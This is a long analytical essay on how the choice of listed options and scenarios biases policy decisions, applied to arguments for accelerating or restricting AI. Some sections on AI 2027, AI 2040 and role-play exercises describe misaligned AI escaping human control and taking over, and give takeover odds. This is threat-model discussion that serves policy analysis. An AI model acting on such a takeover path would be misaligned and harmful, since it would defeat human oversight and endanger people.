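Theorists long thought that an agenda-setter could reach only a narrow range of outcomes if voters looked ahead. Voters who work out where each vote will lead can reject the first proposal in a sequence, so they are harder to steer than those who vote sincerely in each round. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* weakened this view by showing that agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters, once the analysis covers every type of agenda that parliaments commonly use. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) went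 further in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, where they studied a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, and gave an example with four policies.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (no vote) | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The chair's favourite policy is w, but all three voters prefer the current policy, z, to w. The chair proposes y, then x, then w, and the winner of each round becomes the current policy for the next. After three rounds of voting, the current policy is w.

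The voters reason backwards from the last round, where w beats x with the support of voters 1 and 3. In the second round, the voters know that accepting x will lead to w, and that keeping y will lead to x, because x would beat y in the last round. They are therefore choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3, who prefer w, accept x. In the first round, accepting y leads to w, as just shown. Rejecting y only delays the same sequence by one round, so that it ends at x. Voters 1 and 3 therefore accept y as well.

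The voters would all be better off if they could agree to keep z and reject everything else. But everyone knows that voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement in the final round, because they prefer y to z.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets their own favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. This condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more separate dimensions, or when the chair can add local spending to win votes. It usually doesn't hold for decisions with one or two dimensions. The chair also needs a deadline, since other researchers have found that the chair's power shrinks if members can reopen the question indefinitely.

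People who publish scenarios rarely have that much control, because they can't stop a rival from publishing another list or force readers to choose by a certain date. An official who gives a minister three options the evening before a decision comes closer to having it.

### Do people notice missing causes?

Engineers draw a "fault tree" to show how a system might fail, with a branch for each type of cause. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used one to test whether people notice when a list is incomplete. They asked students to imagine 100 occasions when a car failed to start and to estimate how many came from each cause. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree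 without three of the named branches.

A student who noticed that causes were missing should have moved them into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, along with those of a repeat with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would match the full-tree group |
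|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the branches missing from the first pruned tree attributed 39 percent of failures to them. Students who didn't see those branches added only about 6 percentage points to "all other problems", or 16 percent of the missing share. Most of the rest went to the causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. With the second pruned tree, students moved 28 percent of the missing share to "all other problems".

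Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share, though the groups were too small to put much weight on the difference. Expertise appears to have helped, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of the missing share in a subject they dealt with every day.

The experiment compared groups with each other and not with repair records, so it doesn't show whose estimates were right. Different people saw each tree, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the pattern was large, and it appeared again in a second study, in which people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. The researchers also found that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important.

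Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing probability. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may count a missing cause under a branch that is still there, such as a starter problem under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust is the cause, readers of a policy report who know that an advocate wrote the list will probably be more careful. That knowledge would help much less if readers fail to think of what is missing.

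### Do extra options change people's choices?

Marketing researchers have found two ways that adding a product can change how people choose between two others. In the attraction effect, the added product is clearly worse than one of the existing products, which makes that one more popular. In the compromise effect, the added product is more extreme than the existing ones, and the one that becomes the middle choice gains popularity.

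Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky showed in 1992 that adding an option can change how people choose between the existing ones. They offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When they added a second, less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the elegant pen's share rose to 46 percent. In another test, people divided equally between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the choice also included an expensive model, 22 percent chose the cheap camera, 57 percent the mid-priced one and 21 percent the expensive one. Among those who chose one of the original two, the mid-priced camera's share rose from 50 to 72 percent.

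Later researchers had trouble reproducing the attraction effect outside this kind of test. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it appeared when they described products with numbers, such as a price and a quality rating, but generally not when people saw pictures or tried the products. In the same year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn published 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 clearly succeeded. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had discovered it in 1982, replied that it occurs only when people can see at once that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference.

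These failures make the attraction effect a poor guide to how people shop, but it may still apply to government decisions. Officials often set out policies in a table that scores each option on several criteria, which is close to the format in which the effect is most reliable. But a minister who has argued for a policy for years has the kind of strong preference that weakens the effect. The compromise effect may matter more in practice, since neither of the critical papers was about it and policy papers often put a moderate option between two extremes.

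### Is it better to show readers several scenarios?

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. A report with a single vivid scenario may have the same effect, even with a disclaimer that it is not a forecast.

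Showing more scenarios is the usual remedy. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) reviewed research on judgment for policymakers who use scenarios about AI in security planning. They agree that people are more likely to fix on a scenario when it is the only one, but warn that readers given several often settle on one anyway, or become less sure which is more likely. Added detail also makes a scenario more convincing, even though every extra event it requires makes it less probable. These are reasonable inferences from work on other kinds of judgment, but Montgomery and Nelson did not test them on readers of scenario reports.

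A long list of scenarios doesn't help much if they resemble each other. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who reported that 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960. Kanwisher considered such an attack very unlikely and argued that preparing for it led to keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

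In one of the few experiments with people who make such decisions for a living, published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport specialists to judge long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. The specialists' opinion of an investment rose or fell according to how well it did in the scenario they had just considered, but using several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. After working through several, they also tended to prefer more flexible investments. For an advocate, these results suggest that getting the right scenario onto the list matters more than the list's length.

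### The table and its readers respond differently

A list can influence a decision through the arithmetic of a regret table or through the judgment of the people who read the list, and the same change often affects the two differently. The examples below use the options and scenarios from the worked example, where Staged originally won. The entries for readers are predictions based on the experiments above, since nobody has run these tests on AI policy.

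| Change to the list | In the regret table | Among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Add a slightly worse version of Accelerate | No change | Accelerate may look better |
| Add the Perfect Crash Programme | Accelerate replaces Staged | Accelerate may look like the middle course |
| Split Hazard into three disasters with the same payoffs | No change | The danger probably seems greater |
| Remove Hazard | Accelerate wins with no regret | Readers probably notice only part of the gap |
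| Label a scenario "very unlikely" | No change | Some readers give it less weight |

The slightly worse version of Accelerate is a dominated option, so it can sway readers as a decoy but can't change the minimax-regret verdict. Readers who regard the Flawless Treaty as a fantasy may ignore it, or even trust its sponsors less, but including it still switches the verdict to Restrict. The crash programme can both change the verdict and sway readers if they find it believable.

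Even readers don't reliably keep in mind that a scenario is labelled hypothetical. In the 1970s, scientists drew attention to remote risks from recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. According to one account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the scarier scenarios got the most publicity, and many people lost sight of how hypothetical the dangers were. The account is sympathetic to the scientists, and a critic could reply that the public was right to take an untested technology seriously. But the account fits what happened to the IEA's warnings that its scenarios were not forecasts.

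Psychology can also affect the payoffs, because people have to estimate them. For example, a difference of a few points in Staged's payoff in the Rival scenario decided whether Staged won. An expert who had just read a frightening account of a hostile country taking the lead might well choose a lower number. The answer would then depend on how someone wrote the scenario, even though the arithmetic was correct.

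### Would ministers and their advisers do better?

Unlike students in an experiment, ministers can ask for another option, consult people who disagree and take more than a few minutes to decide. Oregon's voters could do little except vote yes or no, so the setter model probably overstates the power of an official who reports to an attentive minister. The model is a better guide when the minister has little time and only one source of advice.

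Expertise gives less protection than one might hope. Besides the mechanics, Slovic and colleagues mention seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it. This tested overconfidence rather than the ability to notice missing items, but experts who are too sure of their estimates have less reason to ask what a list leaves out.

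Politicians seem to be susceptible too. In experiments that Lior Sheffer and colleagues published in 2018, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as other citizens to several common errors of judgment. The wording of a problem strongly affected the risks they would take, and they were more likely than other citizens to stay with a policy if the experimenters presented it as the status quo. The study did not test decoys or missing scenarios, but its status quo result suggests that an adviser could influence a minister without changing the list of options, by choosing which one to describe as the existing policy.

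## Which futures and options do advocates of faster AI development put forward?

Many people who want faster AI development argue that the alternative is bad, much as school officials in Oregon could win larger budgets when a "no" vote would have closed the schools. The AI advocates expect that if their country slows down, a rival will take the lead or millions of people will die waiting for cures. Both are serious possibilities, but most of these advocates write much less about what could go wrong if governments follow their advice.

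Five documents from 2025 and 2026 cover the main arguments. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out federal policy for winning a race against foreign competitors. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) borrows the format of the American scenario *AI 2027* to describe a Europe that responds too slowly to AI and loses its independence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) and *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) weigh the danger of AI against the deaths that delay would cause. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, a small project, compares the chance of an existential catastrophe under a pause and under open development. It displays its inputs, so anyone can test them.

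| Document | Futures included | Futures omitted | Options compared | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | The US or a rival wins the race; criminals or hostile states misuse AI | AI escapes human control; rivals accept limits | Private development with few rules, or "onerous" regulation | A rival sets global standards and gains a military advantage |
| *Europe 2031* | AI advances very fast and Europe falls behind | AI investment crashes; AI models become cheap and interchangeable | Business as usual, or a vast building programme with allies | Dependence on the US or China, or isolation |
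| Bostrom | AI kills everyone, or ends most disease and ageing | Effects on future generations | Never, now, or after a delay of any length | People keep dying, mostly of age and disease |
| Barnett | AI speeds up medicine and growth; AI kills humanity | Similar medical progress without general-purpose AI | Accelerate, or delay by a year or a decade | Nearly a billion avoidable deaths per decade |
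| Lifeboat Foundation | A pause drives labs into secrecy; open labs share their safety methods | By default, a pause that holds | Pause or open development | Other catastrophes that AI could have prevented |

Some of these authors are not simple accelerationists. Juijn and colleagues see a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, possibly causing human extinction, and want a stronger Europe partly to reduce that risk. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Some of the omissions are reasonable. The White House was telling agencies what to do, not comparing policies, and Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work.

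### Rivals who will not stop

The White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On this view, a country that restricts its own companies changes who builds advanced AI but doesn't prevent it from being built.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He added that a country can slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment if it has a comfortable lead over China, but not if the two are nearly level. Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, though he estimates the current lead at only a few months. He warns that a pause could drive work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.

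This is the Rival scenario from the worked example. Restriction does great harm in this scenario only if the rival would have kept going regardless, being first brings a lasting advantage, and the winner stays in control of its AI. The White House assumes that the rivalry exists and that winning is valuable. It compares AI to the space race, but the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit without gaining lasting dominance. Being first in AI may well bring a lasting advantage, but advocates need to explain why AI would differ from space in this way.

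The Action Plan is more cautious about control than its opening suggests. The White House admits that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems, and it funds work on understanding and controlling them. It also wants agencies to test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or nuclear weapons. But the plan offers no option of slowing down if this research falls behind. The White House wants to slow only rivals' AI development, through tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

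The White House wanted to steer federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI laws, while respecting their right to pass "prudent" ones. A related campaign seeks federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Its supporters contrast one national rulebook with a patchwork of fifty state rulebooks. This contrast leaves out how strict the national rulebook would be, although either a strict or a lax one would end the patchwork. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, with no national standard to replace them.

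### Europe's decline as a single storyline

Juijn and colleagues apply the same fear to Europe, which has already fallen behind. In their scenario, Germany and France propose a law requiring European AI for critical public work, and in 2027 a wave of ransomware hits hardest at organisations that have already switched to it. In 2029 the United States rations its best AI by country and halves most of Europe's allocation of computing power. By 2031 it is demanding control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the AI industry needs. The scenario leaves Europe three options: become an American protectorate, hand the future to China or decline in isolation.

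The authors want to spur Europe to act and do not present this as a prediction. They focus on Europe's independence, even though some other aspects of AI may be more pressing. Their recommendations include enormous investment in data centres, an alliance of middle powers, and labour laws that make it easier to adopt AI while supporting the workers it displaces.

In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner shares the sense of urgency in *Europe 2031* but objects that it describes in detail what happens if Europe ignores a correct warning, and not what Europe would lose by acting on a false one. That loss could be large. According to Kaltheuner, *Europe 2031* calls for Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2031, which on its assumptions means going from about 2 gigawatts to 55. Running 55 gigawatts continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a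 year, more than Germany's total electricity consumption in 2024.

Kaltheuner proposes two futures in which much of this spending would be a mistake. Investors might lose confidence in AI and the market might crash, or competing models might become so similar that buyers choose on price. There is some evidence for the second future, since the gap between the best models and their followers, once as long as one to two years, has shrunk to three or four months. The story rules out this outcome by having the United States and China ban the most advanced freely downloadable models. That could happen, but it is a large assumption in a scenario used to recommend depending on American suppliers.

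Fraunhofer ISI's *What can Europe's AI-future look like?* offers a rival, more hopeful set of scenarios. The foresight researcher Kerstin Cuhls describes five futures from workshops with experts, and Europe catches up in three of them. All three depend on considerable effort, such as heavy spending on research, infrastructure or security, so they give little support to business as usual. But they suggest that Europe has more than one way to avoid decline.

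### How many lives does a delay cost?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks AI far more capable than people could cure most of what kills them. His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that successful AI would raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

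$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

That number depends on there being only two options, launching now or never. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a fifth every year. By his formula, the best wait is about 7.3 years, by which time the risk is about 10 percent. Life expectancy is 40 years if people never launch, 700 if they launch now and about 1,060 if they wait. Launching now has no regret when there are only two options, but a regret of about 360 years once waiting is allowed.

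In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research moves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still counts the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. His reading has some basis, since in many of the models the best launch date is earlier than the default. But quoting only the 97 percent figure leaves out the pause that Bostrom favours.

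Barnett's terms are easier to test. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die in the meantime. That estimate looks too high, since about 620 million people die from all causes in a decade, at 170,000 a day, and AI could not save all of them from the first day.

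The comparison still works with the lower number. In a population of 8 billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths, so it would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.8 points to save as many lives as it loses. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, or 2 points, should accept the delay. Barnett should reject it, because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Both value the lives equally but disagree about the evidence on AI safety.

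The case for faster development also depends on whether medicine needs general-purpose AI. Bostrom notes that waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense if people became confident that ageing-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years anyway. When a commenter suggested speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, Barnett replied that they would do far less for health than general-purpose agents. He thinks curing ageing would take whole new industries as well as better research, and that the abilities agents would need to build those industries would also make them dangerous.

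Lost economic growth is a weaker argument for faster AI development than lost lives. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

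### When is use the best way to learn about harm?

Barnett also argues that delay would not make AI much safer. Cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out when this kind of reasoning holds.

In Gans's model, a planner decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability *μ* it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner can discover the damage only through use, and full use in the first period is certain to reveal it. If the planner can then withdraw the AI, full use from the start is worthwhile when

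$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b \ge 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu \le \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the last denominator, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and *δ* is 0.9. A planner who could not learn would use the AI only if the chance of harm was below 33 percent. With learning, the limit rises to 49 percent, because it is worth risking a loss in the first period to find out whether the AI is safe. But if the planner cannot withdraw the AI, the limit for immediate full use falls to 21 percent. When the chance of harm is somewhat above 21 percent, a partial rollout can be best.

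The case for adopting AI quickly therefore depends on harm showing up only in use and on adoption being reversible. If laboratory tests can find the harm, the planner learns nothing extra from adopting early, and an optimistic planner who cannot reverse adoption has a reason to wait. Gans thinks laboratory tests are least useful where AI changes people's behaviour, as in schools or on social media, because they may miss the wider effects.

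These conditions fit some AI risks much better than others. Gans writes mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. In the model, the planner always survives to correct a mistake, whereas an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. Releasing open-weight models, which the White House supports, is also closer to the irreversible case, because anyone can download and modify them and nobody can recall the copies. A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that people find it harder to adapt even to ordinary harms when a technology changes very quickly.

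### The AI Doom Calculator

The Lifeboat Foundation's calculator puts the chance of doom at 99.87 percent under a pause and 17.60 percent under open development. The default settings came from Grok 4.2, an AI model credited as co-author of the book behind the calculator.

In the pause case, 12 labs keep working in secret, and each has a 38 percent chance of building a superintelligence that turns on humanity. Every lab must succeed in making its system safe, so the chance of doom from AI is

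$$1-0.62^{12}\approx 99.7\%$$

The open case has 30 labs, each with an 8 percent chance of failure. Twenty-four share their safety research, and one success among them is supposed to protect everyone. The other six are secret and still add risk. The calculator gives a 9.7 percent chance of doom from AI.

The foundation explains the difference by arguing that an enforced pause would drive development into militaries and countries that refuse to comply, rather than stop it. It argues that secret labs could not learn from each other, whereas an open lab that succeeded would tell the world how it did so. The foundation considers a pause with fewer than ten labs "very unrealistic".

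The table below applies each rule to each case. The totals include the calculator's other dangers, which are nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and physics experiments.

| Rule for the labs | AI doom, pause | AI doom, open | Total doom, pause | Total doom, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 99.7% | 9.7% | 99.9% | 17.6% |
| All must succeed in both cases | 99.7% | 91.8% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
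| One success suffices in both cases | Near 0% | Near 0% | 59.4% | 8.7% |
| Rules swapped | Near 0% | 91.8% | 59.4% | 92.5% |

Swapping the rules reverses the verdict without changing the number of labs or the risk at each one. "One success suffices" is too generous if taken literally, because a lab that fails might finish before any lab succeeds. The published 9.7 percent matches a race in which the labs finish in random order, any failure before the first open success is fatal, and that success ends the danger. If the 12 labs in the pause case ran such a race and shared their results, the chance of doom from AI would be 38 percent and the total 75 percent, and swapping the rules would still reverse the verdict.

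Secrecy would probably make it harder to share safety methods. But leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so the assumption that 24 of 30 labs would share theirs also needs defending. So does the assumption that a dozen secret projects could obtain enough computing power without inspectors noticing. The calculator assumes a different world for each option, with secrecy under a pause and sharing under open development. A regret table would have to show how both options perform in each world.

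Like the lab rules, the foundation's assumptions about timing and nuclear war favour open development. It assumes that superintelligence arrives after 7.6 years in the open case, in time to reduce all the other dangers, but after 21.7 years in the pause case, too late to reduce any of them. It also adds 12 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war under a pause, to account for airstrikes on data centres that break the rules. Under these assumptions, even a pause that removed every risk from AI would have a 59 percent chance of doom.

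Almost no new AI scenario would overturn the verdict against pausing. If the payoff is the percentage chance of survival, pausing has a regret of about 82 points in the published case. An advocate of restriction would need a future in which pausing leads by more than 82 points, but on these settings even a perfect pause leaves only a 41 percent chance of survival, so it can't lead by more than 41. The advocate would first have to dispute the other dangers, such as the 9 percent chance that a physics experiment ends the world.

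### Which entries would change the regrets?

Restriction has the largest regret in futures where a rival gains lasting control, or where AI would have cured ageing within a few years. Bostrom also suggests that a short pause could become a permanent ban, or that chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ends.

Acceleration would have larger regrets in several futures that these authors omit or treat briefly. In one, a rival would have accepted limits that inspectors could check, so racing gives up safety for little gain. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time if neither was ahead when dangerous systems were about to appear. In another, the Late Hazard scenario described earlier, AI turns dangerous only after it has spread. Kaltheuner's market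 crash would matter in a table about European data centres, but hardly at all in one that included extinction, because wasted investment would never be the largest regret there.

Adding extinction to the list of futures may not be enough to make restriction the minimax-regret choice. Suppose an analyst uses Bostrom's simplest model and counts only the remaining years of people alive today. If AI would have been safe, never launching it has a regret of 1,360 years per person. If AI kills everyone, launching it has a regret of only 40 years. Launching is therefore the minimax-regret choice, even if everyone agrees that the chance of extinction is 99 percent. Never launching would give a higher life expectancy at that level of risk.

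Counting future generations could reverse this, because the loss from extinction would then far exceed 40 years per person. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Barnett rejects the argument for AI. He thinks nobody can predict effects that far ahead, and that AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own.

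## Which futures and options do advocates of restricting AI put forward?

Advocates of restriction start with the possibility of AI escaping human control, which most advocates of acceleration write little about. Restriction advocates describe in detail how an AI race could end in extinction or dictatorship, and assume the race will continue unless governments step in. They write much less about futures in which AI progress stalls.

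Three works show the range of their proposals. *AI 2027* (April 2025) forecasts a race between American and Chinese companies, with two possible endings. Its successor, *AI 2040* (July 2026), from the AI Futures Project, recommends a policy called Plan A to avoid both endings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a worldwide halt.

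| Document | Futures included | Futures omitted | Options compared | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A race ends in extinction; a late slowdown leaves a few people in control | AI progress stalls; governments agree on limits early | Race on, or slow down at the last moment | The race continues |
| *AI 2040* | The US and China make a deal; one side cheats; regulators approve dangerous AI; talks fail | AI progress stalls; racing turns out well | Five plans, from racing to a full halt | A race that reaches superintelligence by early 2031 |
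| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with anything like today's methods kills everyone | AI progress stalls; companies learn to control superintelligence in time | Halt worldwide, or keep building | Extinction |

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for one of their omissions, since they spend much of the book arguing that companies will not learn to control superintelligence in time.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

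In *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-4, to speed up its research fiftyfold, but doesn't know whether it can trust it. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain risks losing control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting it down means giving up its lead. In one ending, OpenBrain races on and the AI kills everyone. In the other, it slows down and switches to safer systems, and people survive, but a very small group gains lasting control of the world.

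In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi likens the second ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, because the writers made it work to show that survival was possible in theory. Neither ending includes an agreement between governments, verified by inspections, before the crisis. Plan A later added that option.

The date was early even by the writers' own estimates. When they finished, their median estimates for human-level AI were 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and between 2031 and 2035 for the others, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers (Hamamoto, 2026). By August 2026 the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story, so the early date has held up fairly well.

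### Plan A and its four alternatives

The five plans in *AI 2040* share the same starting point. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president chooses a plan in 2029. If nobody intervenes, companies fully automate AI research in 2030 and build superintelligence about a year later.

- **Plan A, verified slowdown:** The United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres, make almost all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040.
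- **Plan B, fight China:** The president merges the main American labs into one project and sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety work. By 2031 advisers are pushing the president to choose between handing over to the AIs and escalating towards war.
- **Plan C, burn the lead:** The leading American lab slows down for safety, but only by the few months that its lead over China allows.
- **Plan D, race:** Companies automate AI research as fast as they can and may spend as little as 1 percent of their resources on safety.
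- **Plan S, shut it all down:** A worldwide moratorium bans large training runs and research into better algorithms, while existing models stay in use.

Plan A begins with a count of the world's AI chips. Data centre owners and chip manufacturers declare what they have bought and sold, and inspectors check until each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. Meanwhile, companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. Research restarts in 2030, in public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments stop it from advancing further while it works on safety. The final step to superintelligence begins in 2040.

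The writers call this a recommendation, not a prediction. They predict only what would follow if governments adopted it, and in the story it succeeds, "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when doing so serves them.

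### The odds the authors give

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compares the plans in a supplement, "Comparing Possible Plans", and Hamamoto reports the figures. Takeoff here means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world. Lifland splits Plan C in two, using C+ for a slowdown that includes domestic regulation.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
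|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given separately |

The first three columns of figures show Lifland's medians for each plan if the United States attempts it from early 2029, and the last shows the range across five of the authors. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", a slightly broader category. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

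Taken at face value, the figures make Plan A the minimax-regret choice. It leads in both outcome columns, so it has no regret, while racing has a regret of 47 percentage points if the payoff is the chance of avoiding a takeover. Racing also does worse across the authors' range of estimates, which put that chance at 70 to 81 percent under Plan A and 10 to 55 percent under Plan D. For the Plan C story, Ryan Greenblatt, another author, puts the chance of a takeover at about 20 percent, roughly as good as the most hopeful estimate for Plan A.

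Plan A's perfect score also depends on the table giving no odds for the outcomes of Plan S, a halt. Lifland lists Plan S first among the plans that might compete with Plan A, and the authors think it might be better. The only alternatives with odds are ones they think are clearly worse. If Plan S would do better than Plan A in some future, Plan A has a regret there that can't be calculated from the table.

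### Do the rival plans get equally good execution?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* devotes most of its 90 pages to Plan A and only briefly sketches the alternatives. One author said in the online launch discussion that the sketches had less detail and trailed off into ambiguous endings. In the sketches of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, whereas in Plan A it lets them in.

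This is partly a matter of definition, since a Plan C with successful inspections would become something like Plan A. The alternatives also don't all end in disaster. For Plan C, the authors refer readers to the ending of *AI 2027* in which people survive.

The comparison with Plan S is harder to defend. The authors expect even a well-run halt to collapse "within a decade or so" into another race, but the deal in Plan A has to last from 2029 to 2040. They expect Plan A to last longer because governments and voters would be getting richer from AI during the slowdown, and the inspected companies could stay ahead of any secret project. Still, a reader who assumed both agreements would last equally long might rank the plans differently.

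Lifland's odds are fairer than the stories, because they are medians over good and bad ways of carrying out each plan. But the same small group produced all of them, and it had already chosen its favourite plan.

The group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. About ten of them began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one of the ten, however, governments limited computing power without making research public, safety work made little progress, a new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like this had happened about twice. Because these exercises started from an agreement, they also left out the step of reaching one, which the authors consider unlikely.

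In a regret table, the completed deal would have the same problem as the Flawless Treaty, because a president cannot choose China's answer. On Lifland's figures, listing the deal as an option adds 22 points, the gap between Plan A and Plan B, to the regret of every other plan, even in a future where China would have refused. A fairer option would be "offer a verified deal, and fall back on Plan C if China refuses", with the scenarios specifying China's answer.

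The plans leave out other options too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that no plan has the government simply taking over the AI companies. Plan B comes close, but combines the takeover with sabotage. Kokotajlo acknowledges that many other deals were possible, too many to fit into one flowchart, and that the team picked its favourite.

### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project explains why it writes policies as stories. It argues that anyone who proposes a policy should write a detailed and plausible future in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is passing up an action that would serve their own interests. A writer who can't reach a good ending without implausible events or choices has found a weakness in the policy.

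One of the group's examples is the goal of beating China to human-level AI. The slogan doesn't specify what America would do with a one-year lead, so anyone writing a scenario has to decide. Another example is making AI companies liable for harm. In the *AI 2027* crisis, the threat of lawsuits does little to change OpenBrain's choice between losing control of its AI and losing its lead.

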